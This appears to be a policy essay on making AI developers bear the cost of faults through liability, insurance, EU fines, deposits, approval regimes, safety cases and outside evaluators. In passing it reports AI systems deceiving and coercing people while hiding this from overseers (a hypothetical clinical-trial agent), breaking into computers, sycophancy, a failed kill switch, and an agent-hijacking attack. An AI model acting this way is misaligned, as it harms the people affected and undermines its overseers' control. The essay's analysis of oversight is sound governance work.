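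Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives a sense of scale with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The Katrina figure is slightly more than all the cash Anthropic held in June. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, modeled on the US system in which insurers cover the claims of a competitor that fails. A developer facing bankruptcy would lose no more than before, so the scheme wouldn't directly raise its L. Any extra checking would come from competitors watching it more closely to protect their own money.

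### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes to collect the money while the developer can still pay. If a model causes limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

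In the earlier calculation, with k at 0.1, the ordinary damages and a $2 million patch would justify spending less than $1 million on checking. Adding the punitive damages raises the best amount to $52 million.

The award in this example is about 200 times the actual harm, and Weil acknowledges that US courts are reluctant to approve such high multiples. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. He thinks state courts could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers would know the rules before they release anything.

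The jury's estimate is a harder problem. If the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody can tell from one failure which number is right. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can learn from how the system failed. That is a fair point about the alternatives, but it doesn't help a developer predict the damages when deciding how much to check.

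The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. The damage was limited, but a jury would have to decide how likely much worse damage had been.

The proposal also fails if catastrophes come without near misses, as Weil concedes. Developers might also make near misses rarer without making catastrophes rarer. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts this danger and suggests that punitive damages should depend heavily on how closely near misses are linked to catastrophes, so that developers gain little from preventing only near misses.

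### Turning a rare loss into a regular bill

Insurance could turn the cost of a rare disaster into a yearly premium. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of having to pay $10 billion. The expected payout is $100 million a year, and if the insurer adds 25% for its own costs and profit, the premium is $125 million. If tests convince the insurer that the chance is only 0.3%, the premium falls to $37.5 million. Tests that cost $20 million would pay for themselves within three months, even though the disaster might not happen for a century.

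The developer pays the premium before anything goes wrong, so the managers who approve a release see the cost in their own budget. But the premium encourages checking only if it depends on the test results. If the insurer charges $125 million regardless of the results, the developer saves nothing by checking. The insurer also pays for the harm, so L falls to the cost of the patch, and the developer has less reason to check than without insurance.

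Insurers are still deciding which AI risks to cover. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) explains that many ordinary policies, including cyber and general liability insurance, already cover many of them. Some insurers now exclude certain AI incidents because they fear very large claims, while others sell new policies specifically for AI. Exclusions can be hard to apply when, for example, nobody can prove whether a cyberattacker used AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the exclusions as an obstacle to companies that want to use AI.

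Weil wants the law to require insurance and to raise the required amount as models become more dangerous. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover the risk or investors put up enough capital instead. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that insurers would judge the risk more carefully than certifiers paid by developers, because insurers would have their own capital at stake.

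Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers would set prices that encourage AI companies to reduce risk. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI finds considerable room for insurers to reduce harm, but agrees that many conditions would have to be met. *LawAI Research Notes I* warns that compulsory insurance can itself create distortions, which are worst where claims arrive late and insurers have little information. Both conditions apply to AI, where insurers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the millions of past claims they can use to price car accidents.

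Private insurers couldn't pay $5 trillion either. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for losses beyond the private market, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Weil objects that the public then carries the risk of the largest disasters, the ones he most wants developers to prevent. He considers the Act a reasonable way to compensate victims but a poor way to encourage caution.

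*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure these disasters and charge every developer a fee based on its risk. In Baker's example, the fee would be $500 million. Anthropic could afford that but not the $5 trillion, and checks that reduced the chance of a disaster to 1 in 100,000 would save it $450 million. This would close the gap Ball described, provided someone could estimate that chance.

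Trout proposes asking experts, including some at the insured companies, and paying them by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and earns more if the estimate proves more common than the group predicted. This can encourage honesty, but it can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

### European fines

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with the strictest for models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), their providers must test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and other security threats. These duties still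 apply if the provider publishes the model's weights.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 totalled $33.2 billion, according to Sacra, which takes the figures from Anthropic's prospectus. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. The Act bases the maximum fine on the previous financial year's turnover, so the maximum in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion, or almost 38 mask sets at $40 million each.

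A company is much less likely to pay a fine than to pay for a mask set, and it would pay the fine later. The next table shows how likely a fine would have to be for its expected cost to match the cost of the masks or the earlier $140 million respin. It assumes that the company pays the fine three years after the release and expects a 15% return on its money.

| Fine | Equivalent today | Chance needed to match $40 million of masks | Chance needed to match a $140 million respin |
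|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion, the ceiling | $990 million | 4% | 14% |
| $150 million, a tenth of the ceiling | $99 million | 41% | can't match it |

If Anthropic thought it had a 5% chance of receiving the maximum fine, L would rise by about $49 million, which is less than a week's delay would cost on the earlier middle estimate.

The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model by early December 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. (Arab 48 instead says the replies from more than 30 companies concerned safety and security.) Such requests come before formal proceedings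 and don't imply that a company broke the rules. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent came into force on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking it higher, at 7% of turnover or €35 million.

Losing access to the European market could cost a large developer more than a fine. If Europe brought in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at a 45% gross margin, three months without European sales would cost the company about $1.5 billion in gross profit, as much as the maximum fine.

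A fine also punishes a breach of the rules, so it doesn't grow with the harm. A developer may be fined for skipping a required test even if its model is harmless, and may pay nothing for a fault it missed after doing every required test. Fines therefore encourage developers to do the required tests but give them little reason to look for faults those tests don't cover.

### A deposit before release

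A regulator could instead require the developer to post a deposit, or bond, before releasing a model. The developer would get it back after, say, a year, unless the model had failed in a way defined beforehand. American coal companies have to post a bond before surface mining, and get it back once they have restored the land.

A deposit comes closest to a mask bill in timing. Someone other than the developer already holds the money, so the victims or the regulator don't have to pursue a bankrupt company for years. A $100 million deposit that the developer is sure to lose after a serious fault would justify $22.2 million of checks, the same amount as a tenth of the external harm did in the earlier AI example. If the company could otherwise earn 15% on the money and the deposit pays 4%, the deposit also costs the company $11 million a year when nothing goes wrong.

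Two existing proposals for AI share some of these features. AI Frontiers suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The money is set aside in advance, but it belongs to the investors, so the risk affects the developer only through the interest it must pay them. Extinction Bounties, a series of essays, proposes fines that go to whoever reports the offence. It gives private insurers an important role because few individuals or start-ups have tens of millions to set aside.

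Deciding when a developer has forfeited its deposit is much harder than deciding whether a chip works. The developer can't judge its own case, so a regulator, court or independent arbitrator would have to do it. Some failures are easy to define, such as a model breaking into a real company's computers during a test. But if the definition included any way around a model's safeguards, Anthropic would have expected, before launching Fable 5, to lose its deposit. OpenAI would probably have kept a deposit on the sycophantic GPT-4o, because people probably wouldn't have listed flattery as a failure. If the arbitrator recognised only half of the serious faults, the $100 million deposit would justify spending $15.4 million on checks, which would leave a 19% chance of a fault.

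The next table compares these measures on the properties that make a respin bill effective.

| Measure | What it adds to L | Certain? | Prompt? | Hard to waive? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | external harm, if the developer was careless | no | no | unless lawmakers grant an exemption | up to what it owns |
| Strict liability | external harm | only if victims can prove the cause | no | unless lawmakers grant an exemption | up to what it owns |
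| Insurance priced by risk | a premium that falls with better checks | yes | yes | only if the law requires cover | yes |
| EU fine | up to 3% of turnover | no | no | no, the Commission can choose not to fine | yes |
| Deposit | the deposit | if the failure is easy to recognise | yes | if an outsider holds the money | yes |

### Hidden faults and weak checks

Any charge for faults gives a developer a reason to hide them. Google had no deposit at stake, yet it disclosed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them. A developer might also avoid looking for faults so that it has none to report. Regulators could charge less for faults a developer reports and much more for those it conceals. Bounties would also help, because an employee could earn more by reporting a hidden fault than by keeping quiet. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough records can reduce a careful developer's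 liability. But the same records can help a victim prove that the developer knew about a fault, so its lawyers may prefer not to have them.

Deposits and compulsory insurance also favour large companies. A $100 million deposit is less than a thousandth of the cash Anthropic held in June, but few start-ups could raise it. A smaller deposit for smaller companies would keep them in the market, but their models could be just as dangerous. Liability without compulsory insurance favours small companies, because a company with few assets can take a large risk and lose very little.

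Weak checks limit what any of these charges can do, as they did for the chip company. If the developer has to pay the full $1 billion but k is 0.01 instead of 0.1, it should spend $220 million on checks, almost five times as much as with the better checks, and a 10% chance of the harm remains. Its expected total cost is $320 million, compared with $55 million with the better checks. It would therefore gain from spending up to $265 million on research into better checks, which supports Weil's argument for strict liability. A developer that pays only for the $2 million patch gains nothing from such research. If the research fails and the model would earn less than $320 million, the developer would do better not to release it.

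## Could required checks before training or release replace the respin bill?

A charge for faults takes effect only after something has gone wrong and someone has shown who caused it. A required check comes earlier, because the developer has to produce evidence before it may train or release a model, even if it could replace the model within an hour. Chip companies have a natural checkpoint at tape-out, because the next step is paying for masks. AI development has no natural equivalent, so a law, a contract or the company's own rules would have to create one. How much the check constrains the developer depends on who does the checking, what happens when a model fails and who can let it through anyway.

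### Approval before sale

The best-known system of required checks is for medicines. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step.

The company first tests the drug on animals, then checks for basic toxicity in healthy people (Phase I) and for safety and effectiveness in patients (Phases II and III). It must register the drug before human trials start, and the regulator sees the results at about the same time as the company, so a bad trial is hard to hide. After approval, the regulator can still demand more trials, collect reports of side effects and take the drug off the market.

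Companies test more under this system because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves. In the earlier breakdown of a $1 billion drug, trials accounted for about a third of the cost. Carpenter and Ezell add that new drugs are more profitable than old ones, so even a successful company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product. AI developers also depend on their newest models for growth, so a regulator that approves models could have similar influence over them.

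Suppose a regulator blocks every model until its chance of a serious fault is down to 5%. In the earlier calculation, the AI developer with a $2 million patch spent nothing on checks. It would now have to spend $28.9 million if k, the measure of how well checks work, is 0.1. The cost of a late fix would no longer affect the decision. If k were 0.01, the developer would have to spend $289 million, so it would gain a great deal from inventing better checks. A rule that only listed the tests to run wouldn't create that incentive, because the developer could comply just by running them.

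The 5% is hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug approval depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is a particular molecule with a known sponsor, and researchers have long estimated risks such as how often drugs damage the liver. With frontier AI (the most capable models), the product is hard to define, some harms have no known probability, and many companies share the work of building and using a system.

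A regulator that approves models before release would have to decide which updates also need approval. If it approved only models from new main training runs, OpenAI could have released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without asking. If every new filter or instruction needed approval, developers would have to wait before fixing a fault. A workable rule would probably let developers roll back a model or tighten its safeguards at once, and require approval for changes that add abilities or loosen safeguards, though some changes would fall into both categories.

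Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that safety tests before release would be effective, because AI has so many risks and uses and changes so fast. He also argues that inspectors couldn't find secret projects, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. This argument about secrecy is a stronger objection to a worldwide limit on AI development than to approval for products on open sale. Koonin accepts that national oversight can make companies within a country more accountable. Those companies are also easier to watch because there are few of them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

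Approval would also delay useful products. At the earlier middle estimate of $77 million a week, a six-month review would cost Anthropic about $2 billion in gross profit, and its customers would wait six months for the new model's improvements. If competitors had to wait equally long, Anthropic wouldn't lose customers to them. But a start-up might not survive the wait or be able to afford $28.9 million for tests. Applying the rule only to the most capable models would protect most small companies, though not one trying to compete with the leaders.

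The United States does not require checks before an AI model is trained or released. According to Koonin, a presidential order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share frontier models with federal evaluators, and stated that it could not be used to justify mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

### What should the tests measure?

Chip verification compares a design with its specification. AI safety often has no agreed specification, and Vadlamani and colleagues describe much research as working on the principle that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it.

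Their example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did other defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for each group. They were using different definitions of fairness, and a regulator would have to choose a definition before it could pass or fail anything.

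Regulators could begin with the failures that are easiest to specify. "The model must not break into computers outside the test" is much clearer than "the model must be safe". But a rule leaves out more faults the more it relies on such narrow requirements.

Even a well-defined test may predict real use poorly. Users find new purposes for a model, and their behaviour changes in response to it. Companies can also tune a product to the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions. Suppose that a third of the possible serious faults appear only in real use. The $28.9 million of tests that should have reduced the chance of a fault to 5% would then leave it at 33%, and further testing could not bring it below 30%. The developer would still pass the test, and the public would trust the result too much.

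Government testers have found faults that a leading developer missed, although regulators may lack the skill to design good tests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government team examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The team found two new security flaws. It at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The team had early access to the product but did this testing after the release, so its work didn't depend on a power to block the release.

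### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). If a product has no complete specification, a safety case suits it better than a fixed list of tests, because the developer has to explain why the evidence supports the conclusion and a reviewer can challenge any step.

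On 28 September 2026, the day it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

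*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The documents cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the computer environment contains the model, and how monitoring would catch bad behaviour. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. If a problem is discovered that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

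Intel also set its own rules for an expensive next step when it wrote tape-out criteria for the Pentium 4. It went ahead with incomplete test coverage, and OpenAI's leaders could likewise approve a weak case. But Intel's managers knew that a mistake could require new masks or a recall. OpenAI can stop a training run and resume from saved weights, so approving a weak case may have little consequence for the company unless the model does damage first.

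Intel's team had also learned to write its criteria long before the deadline. If OpenAI's staff are still arguing about a case when the GPUs are ready, they will be under pressure to finish. At $3 per GPU-hour, the 20,000 GPUs in the earlier example cost $1.4 million for each idle day.

The safeguards themselves are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring inference, which is running a model rather than adjusting its weights, adds an estimated 20% to the computing required. If inference took half the computing in the earlier $130 million run, monitoring all the inference would add $13 million, about a third of the price of a 3 nm mask set. OpenAI would pay this whether or not the model misbehaved.

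Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz lists them as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would add the board and some technical staff so that the vetoes aren't all held by one level of management. An automatic pause could also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Robinson argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation.

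According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI has since required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The company says its requirements slow releases, but it could relax them without anyone else's permission.

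### Outsiders inside the company

Outside evaluators could show whether a developer follows its own rules. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. The details in the next table come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

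| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which employees they can interview |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | a narrower task than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks at first, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
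| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training | reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it looks bad. Apollo can publish an important claim from an employee only if OpenAI or other evidence confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused.

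Several researchers consider this much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

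Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. A bad assessment leads only to a report, and OpenAI's managers then decide what to do.

A good assessment depends on having enough time and on employees speaking openly, as well as on access. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Employees may also hesitate to help assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after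 ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

### Which checks are compulsory?

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. Six large technology companies signed that accord and agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no penalty.

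Some duties are legally binding. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says its main safety policy also includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices are the easiest for it to drop.

State audit laws will add to the required checks. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it isn't a commitment point for each model. At the pace of the past two years, the lead in AI capabilities would change hands about seven times between one audit and the next. A registry could help if it keeps out unqualified auditors, though a strict entry standard would also leave fewer auditors to do the work.

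The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a developer's plan for private assessors, suggests that a government body might be faster and more independent than private assessors while there are only about five companies to assess. It also argues that the plan's other obligations would have real consequences only if developers remained liable for severe harm.

Courts might require a check sooner. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI couldn't waive a court order, but the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

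Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027 that could supply part of the missing specification. The companies would then help write the rules they have to follow. They know the technology best, but they have reason to prefer rules that they already meet and that newcomers would find expensive.

### A waiting period before public release

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to people who defend computer systems and later to everyone. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this as a game. The developer first commits to a waiting period, during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. Defenders and attackers then respond.

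Each round of the game lasts a week. To protect a program, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code that exploits it, or work backwards from the defender's patch. A better AI model raises the chance that each attempt at a step succeeds.

Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. The estimated chances imply that a defender using it needs an average of 10.2 weeks to send out a patch, while an attacker using it needs 7.1 weeks to find and exploit a flaw, so the attacker is usually ready first. During the waiting period, the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and needs 11.7 weeks, which puts the defender slightly ahead.

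The developer chooses the waiting period, W weeks, that gives the highest value of

defender's welfare − c × W

where c is the cost of each week's delay. In the main example, with two flaws and c set at 0.05, the best choice is 24 weeks, or 168 days. Compared with an immediate public release, this reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. The unit is the damage from one week's attack on a completely unpatched system. The best waiting period gets shorter in steps as c rises, and longer if the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one.

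Landolt and colleagues also randomly varied the models' estimated abilities. Some waiting period was best in 80% to 95% of these trials, depending on which pair of models they compared. The result that waiting helps is therefore more reliable than the 24-week figure, which falls to 12 weeks if there is only one flaw.

Much of the input is guesswork. GPT-5.1 played five security experts and estimated the chances of success from published test results. Nobody measured the cost of delay. The analysis also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got, and that attackers want to do as much damage as possible whatever it costs them.

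The most important assumption here is that the developer cares about all the harm to defenders. At 0.05 a week, a 24-week wait costs the developer 1.2 and benefits defenders by 3.48. A developer that counted less than about a third of that benefit as its own would do better to release at once than to wait 24 weeks, though a shorter wait might still be worthwhile. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may choose too short a wait, and leave how to correct this to later research.

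They also leave out competition between developers. By the earlier estimate, a 24-week wait would cost Anthropic about $1.8 billion in gross profit, minus whatever the early users pay. The leading developer typically stays ahead for only about seven weeks, so attackers might get an equally good model from someone else long before the wait was over. A government could require every developer to wait, but the rule wouldn't bind developers abroad.

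Anthropic voluntarily gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Early access can help large, well-connected companies more than others, since the developer chooses the partners. It also does little to check the model itself, because the partners are looking for faults in their own software and might discover only by accident that the model is deceptive or unreliable.

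### What can buyers insist on?

Buyers can create a checkpoint without a new law by writing an acceptance test into the contract and paying only after the product passes. A developer whose product fails loses money at once, and only the buyer can waive the test. Because developers keep updating their models, the contract could also require them to keep the old version running until each new one passes.

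One customer seldom has enough influence to get a developer to run an expensive test. A company that pays $100,000 a year brings in about $45,000 in gross profit at the margin used earlier, so a developer wouldn't run a $1 million test to keep it. If a hundred such customers ask for the same test, they bring in $4.5 million a year, and the test becomes worthwhile. Governments can put together larger contracts, and their choice of tests may influence what other buyers ask for.

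Private buyers will mostly test for what could hurt them, such as wrong answers or leaked data. They have little reason to pay to test whether the model would help a stranger commit fraud. Public buyers could demand such tests on behalf of everyone else, but an agency that urgently wants a new model may accept a weak result.

The next table sets out how the main measures would work.

| Measure | Who checks | After a failure | Who can waive it | Compulsory for AI developers now? |
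|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | a regulator, using the developer's tests | no release | the regulator or lawmakers | not in the US |
| OpenAI's safety cases | its own staff and leaders | the training run stops | the same leaders | no |
| Embedded evaluators | outside organisations | a critical report | the developer, by limiting access | no |
| Staged access | partners, mainly testing their own software | the partners fix their software | the developer | no |
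| Acceptance test | the buyer | no payment | the buyer | only where a contract includes it |

### Which measures make the checks better?

Drug-style approval could stop a release most reliably, but it would do little good if the tests were poor. Outside evaluators can't stop anything at present, yet they may do more to raise k. Suppose they catch half the serious faults that a developer misses. To get the same improvement from its own checks, the developer would have to spend another $6.9 million at a k of 0.1, or $69 million at a k of 0.01. Outsiders are therefore most valuable where the developer's checks are weakest. But they have to look for different faults, because if they rerun the developer's tests, they will mostly miss what it missed.

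A safety case can improve checks if the person writing the dissent finds a real gap and the company designs a test for it. Publishing the methods would let other developers use the same test. Acceptance tests could help in a similar way, because buyers know their own uses better than the developer does. But buyers who keep their tests secret to stop developers from training for them can't share what they learn as easily.

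According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show adequate safeguards before their models are allowed to cross each set level of capability. To cross the first level, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, which OpenAI finds harder as they become more capable. Common standards would also keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones.

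The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. If someone did enforce them, a developer would have to stop when its checks became too weak, even if its model had not yet done anything wrong.
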